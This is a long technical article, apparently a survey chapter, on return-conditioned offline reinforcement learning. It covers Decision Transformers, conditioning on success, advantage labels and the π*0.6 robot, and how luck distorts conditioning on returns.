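In 2022, Scott Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler network and kept the return as an input. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this network matched the Decision Transformer on most D4RL tasks with a small fraction of the parameters, which suggests that the conditioning mattered more than the architecture. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) found that the Decision Transformer needed more data than CQL but was a substantially better choice when rewards were sparse and the data was low-quality. Increasing the amount of data fivefold multiplied its average Atari score by 2.5.

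But the cloning method in that comparison imitated the entire log. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the sparse-reward tests with filtered cloning, which imitated only the top 10% of episodes on D4RL and only the successful episodes on two robot-arm tasks. Filtered cloning beat Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL logs, with an average of 78.2 against 75.4, and did slightly better on both arm tasks. Its network had about half as many parameters and trained about three times faster.

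Omori and colleagues explain the result with a thought experiment. If an episode can only succeed or fail, the return token just marks which episodes succeeded, and deleting the failed ones has much the same effect. One of their results is some evidence that the Decision Transformer benefits from poor data. Its average score fell to 72.9 when they trained it on the filtered D4RL logs, although this drop was smaller than the variation between runs.

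A filtered clone offers only one level of performance. The return token can still be useful to users who want to choose the level themselves, provided the model achieves roughly the return they request.

### How closely the achieved return follows the request

Chen and colleagues varied the target return and plotted it against the average return achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task and almost identical on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, the model could exceed the best return in the log.

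Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured the gap more systematically. For each log they chose seven evenly spaced targets, from the bottom 5% of recorded returns to the top 5%, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. The Decision Transformer's average error ranged from 7 to 37 points across twelve robot logs and was 184 points on Qbert. With Ant, a four-legged robot, the return-to-go fell in an almost straight line to well below zero for every target, which means the robot kept collecting reward at about the same rate after it had earned what the user requested.

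This is partly consistent with the curves from 2021. Chen and colleagues drew their robot curves from logs of an agent's whole training history, which contain behaviour at many levels of skill. On the same kind of log, Tanaka and colleagues found errors of only 7 points for HalfCheetah and 8 for Walker. The model seems to match the requested score best when the log includes behaviour that earned a range of scores.

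The other part of their explanation concerns attention. In the Ant model's first layer, most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to return tokens, so little information about the requested return reached the predicted action. Their alternative processes returns separately. One component attends only to return tokens, and another uses the current return-to-go to rescale the representations of states and actions. This reduced the average error by about 45% on the robots and 66% on Atari. Both models trained on the same logs, so the original model had failed to use information in them. On the HalfCheetah log from a single mediocre policy, the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Differences in return within such a log may be mostly due to chance, which would leave a network little to learn about how to produce a requested return.

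Yang and Zhang (2026) tested a wider range of requests in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, including some that the logs cover poorly or not at all. The Decision Transformer's error averaged 21.4 points over nine logs, and on HalfCheetah its behaviour hardly changed with the request. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) also found that the Decision Transformer often missed targets where the logs had little data, and that having a second model choose among its proposed actions brought the results closer to the request.

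A model that achieves higher returns may still match the requested return less closely. Yang and Zhang compared the Decision Transformer with QT, a variant that adds a learned value function and pushes the policy towards high-value actions. When conditioned on a high return, QT scored higher, averaging about 90 against 76, but its error across different requested returns was also higher, at 34.2. The value function pushed QT towards high returns whatever the user had requested. The Lunar Lander agent of Srivastava and colleagues behaved similarly, scoring above 200 for almost any command.

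Yang and Zhang's own method instead changes the requested return slightly during training and uses the value function to penalise the network if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower request to an action with a higher one. The average error fell to 9.0, while the average score rose to about 95. A model can therefore follow the requested return and also score highly, but training has to reward both.

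### Only the latest return matters

The original model receives all of the last *K* returns-to-go. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, show that the older ones are redundant under standard assumptions. Each return-to-go minus the next one equals the reward in between:

$$\hat R_t - \hat R_{t+1} = r_t$$

The whole list therefore contains the same information as the latest return-to-go and the rewards already received. In the robot's run, we can tell from the sequence 6, 7, 8 that there were two rewards of −1, but we could also work that out from the moves and squares. If past observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the state of the environment, past rewards don't help the model choose its next action.

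Their simplified model sends only states and actions through the transformer. The latest return-to-go then scales and shifts the output just before the network predicts an action, so it multiplies the internal signals, as the command did in the upside-down agents of Srivastava and colleagues. The average score over nine D4RL datasets rose by about 10%. Almost half of the gain came from one Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

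Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving the latest return a more direct effect on the action, although Wang and colleagues attribute it to removing redundant tokens. When they kept the original architecture and only hid the older returns, no score changed by more than 1.5 points. The older tokens were therefore dispensable, but hiding them did little to improve the scores.

The argument has exceptions. Past rewards can matter if they reveal something the observations do not, and a list of past goals can matter if an outside party changes the goal for reasons the model cannot infer from the episode.

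### What a return can and cannot request

The return token lets a user ask for more or less of one reward, the one used to label the training data. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that asking for less could be useful for computer-game opponents that match a player's skill, or for an animated figure that walks when given a low return and runs when given a high one.

Changing the requested return does not change the reward function. Suppose the nine-square robot has learned from returns that count only coffee, and the user now wants it to fetch the battery. The best possible return for fetching the battery is 9, but a user who enters 9 when the robot is in the starting corner is requesting a coffee return of 9, which is impossible from there. No other number would help, because every number refers to the coffee reward.

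Even when the reward stays the same, the token leaves out a great deal. "Right, right, up, up" takes the robot to the coffee through the battery's corner, while "up, up, right, right" avoids that corner. Both routes return 7, so a user cannot use the return to choose between them. In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) object both that very different futures can share a return and that a return depends on a task-specific reward function. Their model first learns from logs without rewards, conditioning its actions on its own prediction of the future. For a new reward function, it then collects new episodes, trains value networks on them, and updates the policy. On reward functions absent from pretraining, it averaged 87.3, against 66.6 for a return-conditioned Decision Transformer. Because this method requires further training for a new objective, it does not give a fixed model a new goal.

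One of Yang and Zhang's experiments may look like a counterexample. They trained models on ordinary HalfCheetah data, where the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and then tested them on running at a specified speed, where the reward function penalises any deviation from that speed. They adjusted for differences between the two tasks in rewards, observations and episode length. They then used a linear formula to convert the desired speed into a target return, and controlled the robot's behaviour through that return alone. Their model scored −142.3, where higher is better, and the standard Decision Transformer scored −764.6. A model that trained on the speed task and also received short expert demonstrations scored −38.6.

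The fixed model performed a new task, but only because speed and the old reward rise together. The user, or here the formula, had to translate the new objective into an amount of the old reward. That is possible only when the desired behaviours have different returns, so it would not work for the robot's two routes to the coffee, which have the same return.

### Widening the command

Nothing in hindsight relabelling requires the command to be a return. In *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021) define a command *z* as the desired value of any statistic *I* of the future trajectory *τ*. The policy should make the difference *D* between the two as small as possible:

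$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[D(I(\tau), z)\right]$$

Hindsight relabelling sets *z* = *I*(*τ*), which makes the difference zero for every recorded trajectory. The result is the Decision Transformer if *I* sums the rewards, or a goal-conditioned policy if *I* extracts the final state.

Furuta and colleagues tried two richer statistics. Their Categorical Decision Transformer takes a histogram, for example of how often the robot should move at each speed. They trained it on a HalfCheetah running at speeds between 0 and 3, leaving out 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and then requested those three. The average distance between the requested and achieved speed distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.14 for the histogram model and 0.86 for a Decision Transformer that received only the sum of the speeds. In another test, each training episode contained either running or backflipping, but the histogram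 model could run and then backflip within a single episode. Its distance from the target was 1.6, compared with 2.7 for the Decision Transformer, although an existing imitation method did about as well as the histogram model.

The Bi-directional Decision Transformer takes an entire trajectory as its command, so the user no longer has to choose a feature such as speed. A second transformer reads the trajectory's states in reverse order and compresses them into a summary, from which the policy is meant to reproduce the behaviour. On standard robot data, its speed distributions were somewhat less accurate than those of models that received the speed information explicitly.

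Other variants replace the return with a few numbers that describe behaviour. *The Quality-Diversity Transformer* (Macé, Pierrot and colleagues, 2023) used an end position for Ant, and the share of time each foot should touch the ground for HalfCheetah. An evolutionary algorithm produced a large collection of policies with different behaviours, and policies selected from it generated 300,000 training trajectories. The command stayed the same throughout an episode because a version that counted down what remained had performed worse.

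With the trained model, the Ant robot, which is about 2 units across, finished an average of 2.9 units from the requested position on a plane 30 units wide. Choosing the closest policy from the original collection gave an average of 3.0, so a single network had replaced the whole collection without losing accuracy. This accuracy depended on consistent examples, and the average distance rose to 4.6 when the training policies behaved erratically.

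A reward function can also be part of the command. Furuta and colleagues include earlier methods that start from a family of reward functions and label each trajectory with the one under which it scores best. In the nine-square world, the family might contain one reward for coffee and one for batteries. An episode that ends at the battery would become an example of pursuing the battery reward, and a user could switch between the two rewards. But the designer must choose the family before training, just as the designer of a histogram model must choose which feature to count.

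A whole trajectory is a less restrictive command, but it requires an example of the desired behaviour, and the example does not show which of its features matter. A recording of the route to the coffee through the battery's corner leaves unclear whether the user wants the coffee or that route. A single recording also cannot express an instruction such as "fetch the coffee, but if the way is blocked, come back", because it shows what to do in only one of the two cases.

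## What conditioning on success computes

A target return and a histogram of speeds are very different commands, but hindsight relabelling trains a model towards the same kind of policy in both cases. Write *g* for the requested outcome and *π*<sub>0</sub> for the behaviour policy. Among all the recorded visits to a situation *s* that ended in *g*, count how often each action came next. A network with unlimited data and a perfect fit would output exactly these frequencies. By Bayes' rule they equal

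$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{P(a, g \mid s)}{P(g \mid s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\cdot\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis on this formula. The first factor is how often the behaviour policy takes the action. The second is the probability of the requested outcome after that action, divided by its probability from *s* in general.

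Conditioning on success usually differs from choosing the best action. Suppose a robot came to a fork 100 times, went right 80 times and up 20 times, and reached its goal 24 times after going right and 12 times after going up. Going up is twice as likely to succeed (60% against 30%), so a policy that maximised success would always go up. But 24 of the 36 successes began with going right, so the conditioned policy goes right two times out of three. The two policies agree when only one action can produce the outcome. If the robot had never succeeded after going right, the conditioned policy would always go up, however rarely the robot had gone up in the log.

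The formula also rates an action by what the behaviour policy did afterwards, not by what a better policy could have done. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors. The left door leads to ten buttons, one of which always delivers coffee. The right door leads to a machine that delivers coffee one time in five, whatever the robot does. In the logged data, the robot picked doors and buttons at random, so it got coffee 10% of the time on the left and 20% on the right. Conditioning on coffee makes the robot press the correct button whenever it is in the left room, but sends it there only one time in three. Its success rate rises from 15% to about 47%. Dynamic programming would reach 100%, because it values the left door by the best button behind it.

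This example depends on the machine being unreliable. In an environment without randomness, a robot that follows the conditioned policy only retraces routes that led to the outcome, so it always achieves that outcome. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy is optimal in such an environment if the user requests the best achievable return and the log contains that return from every starting state. Real environments and logs often violate these conditions.

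### Two arms that are almost equal

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an example in which conditioning achieves almost nothing. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers. Here arm 1 pays out with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls them equally often, so half of its pulls succeed. For arm 2, the formula gives

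$$\pi(\text{arm 2} \mid \text{success}) = 0.5 \times \frac{0.505}{0.5} = 0.505$$

The conditioned policy pulls arm 2 with probability 0.505 and arm 1 with probability 0.495, so its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap between the behaviour policy and the optimum. More data would not help, because these figures already assume perfect training. The gain is small because success is only weak evidence of which arm was pulled, and the conditioned policy uses no other information.

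### The optimisation problem behind it

So what, if anything, does conditioning on success optimise? Russo's answer needs some notation. *V*(*s*) is the behaviour policy's probability of success from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability after it takes action *a* there. The difference *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) is the *advantage* of the action. When the requested outcome is success, the Bayes formula becomes

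$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

If an action raises the chance of success by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, conditioning on success raises the action's probability by a tenth.

Russo proves that this policy is the exact solution to a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods, which include PPO, look for the largest estimated improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. They need the limit because the estimate comes from the old policy's data and becomes unreliable further away. The problem that conditioning solves is

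$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2(s) \le \sum_s d_+(s)\,I(s)$$

Here *d*(*s*) is the average number of visits to *s* per recorded episode, and *d*<sub>+</sub>(*s*) is the same average over successful episodes only. The chi-squared term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one,

$$\chi^2(s) = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\right)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

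and *I*(*s*) is the *action-influence*, which measures how much the chance of success depends on the action the behaviour policy happens to pick. To calculate it, take the standard deviation of *Q*(*s*, *a*) over those actions, divide it by their mean, and square the result.

In ordinary trust-region methods an engineer chooses the limit, but here the data determine it. Russo also shows that the conditioned policy uses up the whole allowance at every state:

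$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)}{V(s)} = \chi^2(s) = I(s)$$

The relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are equal. Conditioning changes the probability of each action by the fraction *A*/*V*. Substituting this into the formula for either of the first two gives the average of (*A*/*V*)² over the behaviour policy's actions, which is another way to write the action-influence. For the bandit, all three equal (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001. If only one action can succeed and the behaviour policy takes it a tenth of the time, all three equal 9, and conditioning moves all the probability onto that action.

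"Improvement" in this equation means the gain from changing one choice and then carrying on as before. For the choice of door, it is 1/9, because going right more often raises the chance of coffee from 15% to 16.7% if the robot still presses buttons at random. The actual gain is much larger because the robot also learns which button to press. Russo proves that the actual gain is never smaller than the action-influence, so exact conditioning on success cannot make a policy worse and can fail only by leaving it almost unchanged.

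An engineer can therefore easily detect failure without running the new policy, by comparing the two policies' action probabilities along recorded successes. If the probabilities barely differ, the engineer can expect little improvement.

The chi-squared measure also restricts rare actions unusually tightly. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in 10,000 visits and the limit on change is 1. A new policy can then take that action at most about 1% of the time under the chi-squared measure, compared with about 16% under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which most other methods use. However, dropping common actions adds fairly little to the chi-squared measure, so a policy can concentrate on one action as long as the log contains plenty of it.

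### When the success label is only a stand-in

Russo's guarantee applies to the exact conditioned policy, but a trained network only approximates that policy. In a deterministic environment, the success rates of the two policies differ by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which the network's loss per episode exceeds its minimum. An excess loss of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to ten percentage points. If the log mixes several policies, the model's input must also include the history, because the next action depends on which policy is acting.

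The other condition is that success is a yes-or-no event that matches the true objective. Many tasks have graded returns. Russo shows how to convert these into success labels without distortion by scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labelling each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. An episode with a scaled return of 0.7 then has a 70% chance of counting as a success, and a higher success rate means a higher average return.

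It is more common to count an episode as a success if its return exceeds some threshold. Russo calculates what this does to the improvement in the true objective at each state:

$$\frac{\text{improvement with the threshold}}{\text{improvement with the true objective}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}}\times \text{correlation}$$

*Ĩ* is the action-influence on the chance of passing the threshold. The correlation is between each action's advantage for passing the threshold and its advantage for the true objective. A threshold can help by separating the actions more sharply, but it does harm if the actions that pass it most often are not the ones with the best average on the true objective.

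Russo illustrates both effects with 100 arms. One special arm pays 0.9 on average and rarely much more or less. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly pay close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the special arm passes about 92% of the time and a typical ordinary arm about 30%, so conditioning favours the special arm more strongly than the undistorted labels would. With a threshold of 0.99, the special arm passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical ordinary arm about 6%, so conditioning moves probability away from the best arm. A user who gives a Decision Transformer an extreme target return similarly risks selecting for luck.

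### Sharpening the policy with an exponent

Even with the right success label, plain conditioning was far too cautious in the two-armed bandit. One remedy is to raise the second factor of the Bayes formula to a power *β*:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s, g) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

A *β* of 0 gives the behaviour policy and a *β* of 1 gives plain conditioning. As *β* grows, the policy concentrates on the recorded action with the highest estimated chance of success. The table shows the effect on the bandit when the estimated success rates are correct and when they are reversed.

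| *β* | Probability of the better arm, correct estimates | Probability of the better arm, swapped estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With correct estimates, a *β* of 100 closes 76% of the gap to the optimum. But the exponent amplifies estimation errors just as strongly. If the log contains 1,000 pulls of each arm, the worse arm will look better about a third of the time. This mistake barely hurts plain conditioning, but sharpening turns it into a strong preference for the worse arm.

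Sharpening can also lower the success rate when every estimate is exact. In the two-door example, coffee was twice as likely behind the right door when buttons were pressed at random, so with a large *β* the robot always goes right. It then succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 47% under plain conditioning.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sharpened policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy if the estimates are exact and the success factor rises with the advantage. The doors example is consistent with this result, since 20% is still better than the original 15%. The result doesn't guarantee that a larger *β* is better than a smaller one.

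They also found a way to apply the exponent to a trained network at run time. Their policies are diffusion or flow models, which start with random numbers and turn them into an action through many small corrections. During training they hide the command in a tenth of the examples, so that one network learns both the behaviour policy and the conditioned policy. At run time the network computes each correction once without the command (*v*<sub>0</sub>) and once with it (*v<sub>g</sub>*), and the program combines them:

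$$v = v_0 + \beta\,(v_g - v_0)$$

With *β* above 1, the result goes beyond the conditioned policy, in the direction that the command changed the behaviour. The user can adjust *β* without retraining.

Frans and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated maze-navigation and object-handling tasks, where the command was a goal state. Compared with plain conditioning, a *β* of 3 raised the success rate on 17 tasks and lowered it on three. Success rose from 4% to 30% in the largest maze for a simple moving point, and from 13% to 37% on a task that involved moving a cube using camera images. Many of the other gains were small, and success on the hardest puzzles stayed at or near zero. In separate tests with a learned value function, increasing *β* improved the policy only up to a point.

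### Using the advantage as the command

All these commands describe the outcome of an episode, which also depends on luck and later actions. *Advantage conditioning* labels each recorded action with an estimate of its advantage. The network learns to produce actions that match the label, and at run time the user requests a high advantage.

If the label is a number, however, the user gets actions that match the number, not the best available ones. A request for an advantage of 2 makes an action with an advantage of 3 no more likely than one with an advantage of 1, if both were equally common in the log. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, show that sharpening does not solve this. If *y* is the requested advantage and the labels have normally distributed noise with variance *σ*², the sharpened policy is

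$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\,(y - A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

so a larger *β* only makes the policy match *y* more precisely.

Their solution is to compute each correction for a high request *y*<sub>+</sub> and for a low request *y*<sub>−</sub>, and to push the action along the difference between them. The *A*² terms are the same for both requests and cancel. That leaves

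$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,(y_+ - y_-)}{\sigma^2}\,A(s,a)\right)$$

where *w* is the strength of the push. The preference for an action now rises with its advantage, however high that is. Together with changes to training, this method outperformed earlier reinforcement-learning methods across 26 long simulated tasks in which rewards were rare.

A simpler option is a binary label for whether the advantage is above some threshold. Requesting "above the threshold" does not penalise an action for being too good.

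### A robot with two commands

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used such a label in a large robot model of the same name from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a text, and outputs movements for two arms. The text specifies what to do, for example "make me an espresso", and how well to do it, as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

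Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), explains why imitating people was not enough. A small error, such as slightly misplacing the gripper, puts the robot in a situation unlike those in its training data, which makes a larger error more likely. Training on the robot's own attempts can help, but only if the training procedure can distinguish good actions from bad ones. For example, a robot that grips an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle may not fail until it tries to insert the holder, and the outcome of the episode does not show that the grip was the mistake.

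Amin and colleagues trained a second network as a value function, which predicts from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty at the end for failure. The network outputs a probability for each of 201 intervals covering the range of possible returns, and the value is the average of this distribution.

During training on a particular task, the advantage of an action is calculated from two predictions of the number of steps remaining, made 50 steps apart. Suppose the network predicts that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50.

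Amin and colleagues set the threshold for a positive label separately for each task, usually so that about 40% of the robot's recent attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they made it stricter, at about 10%. They labeled human corrections as positive regardless of the value function's estimate. They hid the label in 30% of the training examples, which makes it possible to sharpen the policy at run time by raising *β*. High values could cause overly aggressive motions, so they relied mainly on the threshold and kept *β* moderate at most, such as 1.5 to 2.5.

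The training procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, with every label set to positive.
3. Let the robot attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
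4. Retrain the value function and then the policy on all the data for this task, starting again from the networks of step 1. Return to step 3 if necessary.

The table compares the final models with the models from step 2. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Change from practice on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% after two rounds; success above 90% after the first |
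| Fold varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled after the second; folding and labelling each succeed about 90% of the time |

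In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position from which the earlier model often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The espresso model also ran for 13 hours without stopping.

Amin and colleagues compared advantage conditioning with two other ways of using the same data to train a robot to fold T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression imitates all the actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. Its policies succeeded reasonably often but were slow. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on how far the policy could change, and did not perform well. Both methods had much lower throughput than advantage conditioning, even though they trained on data that the advantage-conditioned robot had collected, which should have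 given them a slight edge.

The robot receives the label "positive" both before and after practice, but its weights change in between, so these gains do not show that a fixed model can do better on request. Each round of retraining also changes what "positive" means, because the value function then compares actions with a better mixture of behaviour. The label refers to speed and success at the instructed task, so a user could not use it to ask for gentler handling of the cups.

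Repeated rounds of conditioning can achieve more than an exponent because each round evaluates early choices by the improved behaviour that now follows them. In the two-door example, after one round of conditioning on coffee, the robot always presses the correct button in the left room. In new data, the left door therefore leads to coffee every time, and a second round sends the robot there 71% of the time. Its success rate rises to 77%, and a third round brings it to 94%. Russo shows that if one collects new data after every training step, repeated conditioning on success becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

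### Getting the label to affect the action

The formulas above assume that the network has learned to use its command, but networks that receive an advantage as the command often have not learned to use it. Zhou and Levine tested a standard advantage-conditioned policy on 20 simulated tasks. Replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction of the weight updates during training. Raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the action less than half as much as drawing new random starting numbers did. A larger transformer did not solve the problem.

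They therefore split the policy into two parts, one that never receives the advantage and one that learns only the adjustment the advantage should make. They also had the model propose additional actions for each recorded situation and labelled them with estimated advantages, so that training covered good and bad actions in the same situation. After these changes, the policy's actions matched the requested advantage much more closely.

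In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in physical robots. For each of two tasks, they trained policies on 100 clean demonstrations and 100 full of failed attempts and recoveries. They identified two ways the quality label can lose its effect. The label may be wrong, because a small error in the value estimate can push an action across the threshold. It may also be correct but have little influence, because it enters as a few words of text and must pass through the large vision-language part of the model before reaching the part that produces movements.

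To get better labels, they trained a classifier to judge directly from two images of an episode whether the robot had made enough progress between them. To give the label more influence, they fed it into every layer of the part of the model that produces movements. There it rescales the internal signals, much as the command does in some upside-down agents. The table gives each policy's success rate over 30 attempts.

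| Policy | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data, no label | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Label from a value threshold, as in π\*0.6, given as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Strongest earlier label-based method, given as text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Label from the new classifier, given as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Label from the new classifier, fed into every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

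The best policy beat the strongest earlier method by ten successes on bowls and seven on keys. The separate effects of the two changes are less certain, because each result comes from only 30 attempts. On keys, for example, moving the label from the text into the layers added five successes.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used the same route to specify the task, training one policy to unscrew bottle caps, stack bowls and hang keys. When the policy received its task only in words, it succeeded 0%, 26.7% and 0% of the time, respectively. When they also fed a task number into every layer, the rates were 73.3%, 80.0% and 50.0%. The demonstrations were therefore good enough to teach all three tasks, but the policy trained on words alone had evidently not learned to let the instruction determine its movements. Feeding in a task number fixes this only for tasks on the designers' list,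 whereas a user can describe a new task in words.

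## Errors from luck and from the model's own actions

Conditioning does not distinguish an outcome caused by the recorded actions from one due to chance. In a random environment, an episode may have a high return because of good luck, which a model will not reproduce by copying the actions.

### When a high target selects for luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two small examples, here with their randomness parameter set to 0.1. In one, an agent can play safe, which always pays 0.9, or gamble, which pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy did both equally often, so it averaged 0.5. A user who wants as much as possible asks for 1, the highest return in the log. Only gambles ever paid 1, so the Bayes formula gives

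$$\pi(\text{safe} \mid 1) = 0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.05} = 0$$

The model always takes the gamble and gets an average return of 0.1. More data would not change this, but requesting a return of 0.9 would make the model choose the safe action, because only that action ever produced 0.9.

The other example has a good machine that pays 1 nine times in ten and a bad machine that pays 1 one time in ten. Both pay nothing otherwise. The behaviour policy chose the good machine only a tenth of the time, so it averaged 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Conditioning on a return of 1 gives

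$$\pi(\text{good} \mid 1) = 0.1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.18} = 0.5$$

The conditioned policy averages a return of 0.5, while always using the good machine would average 0.9. There is no better return to request, because the log contains only returns of 0 and 1.

Conditioning lowered the average return in the gamble from 0.5 to 0.1, but with the machines it only fell short of the best possible average. With the machines, the average return equals the chance of getting 1, so by Russo's theorem conditioning cannot lower it. In the gamble, the two differ. When the request is for exactly 1, a payment of 0.9 counts as a failure, just like a payment of 0, so the model ends up with a small chance of exactly 1 instead of a good average.

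Asking for a realistic return does not always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with two gambles that have negative average returns and a safe action that always returns 1, which is the best policy's return. One of the gambles returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the log contains every action equally often, a third of the episodes that returned 1 are lucky outcomes of this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

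Paster and colleagues point out that the problem is hard to see on the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots, because they involve little or no randomness. Driving a car or holding a conversation involves much more. In 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still listed the problem of luck as a fundamental limitation of the Decision Transformer.

### How much randomness conditioning can tolerate

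Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall below its target. It applies to episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. There are three further assumptions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with probability at least *α*.
- **Near-determinism.** Every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most *ε*.
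- **A consistent target.** After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received. The Decision Transformer's subtraction ensures this.

If *R̂*<sub>1</sub> is the target return and *J* is the average return the policy achieves, both averaged over starting states, then

$$\hat R_1 - J \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

The left side is the shortfall. On the right, *ε*/*α* limits the share of recorded successes that can be due to accidents. If accidents happen with probability *ε* and successes with probability *α*, then at most a fraction *ε*/*α* of the successes can contain an accident at a given step. The 2 adds a smaller term that does not depend on coverage. The factor *H*² appears because an accident can happen at any of *H* steps and can reduce the reward by up to *H*.

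For the two machines, *ε* is 0.1, *α* is 0.18 and *H* is 1. The bound is 0.1 × (5.6 + 2) = 0.76, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. For the gamble, *α* is 0.05 and the bound is 2.2, which is larger than the largest possible reward, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the shortfall.

Making the environment more predictable does not necessarily help, because *ε* matters relative to *α*. If the gamble paid 1 only once in a million tries, the environment would be almost deterministic, but returns of 1 would be correspondingly rare in the log. The ratio *ε*/*α* would still be 2, and a model asked for a return of 1 would still gamble every time.

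The bound also requires a smaller *ε* for longer episodes. With 100 steps and a target that a tenth of the episodes achieve, *ε* must be at most 1 in 12,000 to guarantee coming within 10 points of the target. This is a worst case, and many environments will tolerate a larger *ε*, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that for some problems the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

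Dynamic programming does not require a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target, because it averages over everything that may follow an action. However, the log must cover the actions of a good policy, and the network must be able to represent the values that the method computes. Such coverage can take a great deal of data even in a deterministic environment.

### Asking only for what the agent controls

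When Paster and colleagues filter their gambling log for returns of 1, the remaining episodes come from a world in which the gamble always wins. No policy could have produced such a log in the real game. They prove that a conditioned policy reliably achieves a goal *z* only if this distortion is absent:

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Knowing that an episode achieved *z* must not reveal anything about how the environment responded to the actions. Returns and final states usually fail this test in a random environment.

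Their method, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with a label that passes it:

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. It trains to make the cluster useful for predicting the agent's actions, but useless to a rival network that predicts the next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the log with these averages in place of the actual returns.

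In the gambling game, the clusters can group episodes by the action taken. Winning and losing gambles then share a label of −2.5, and only the safe action has a label of 1.

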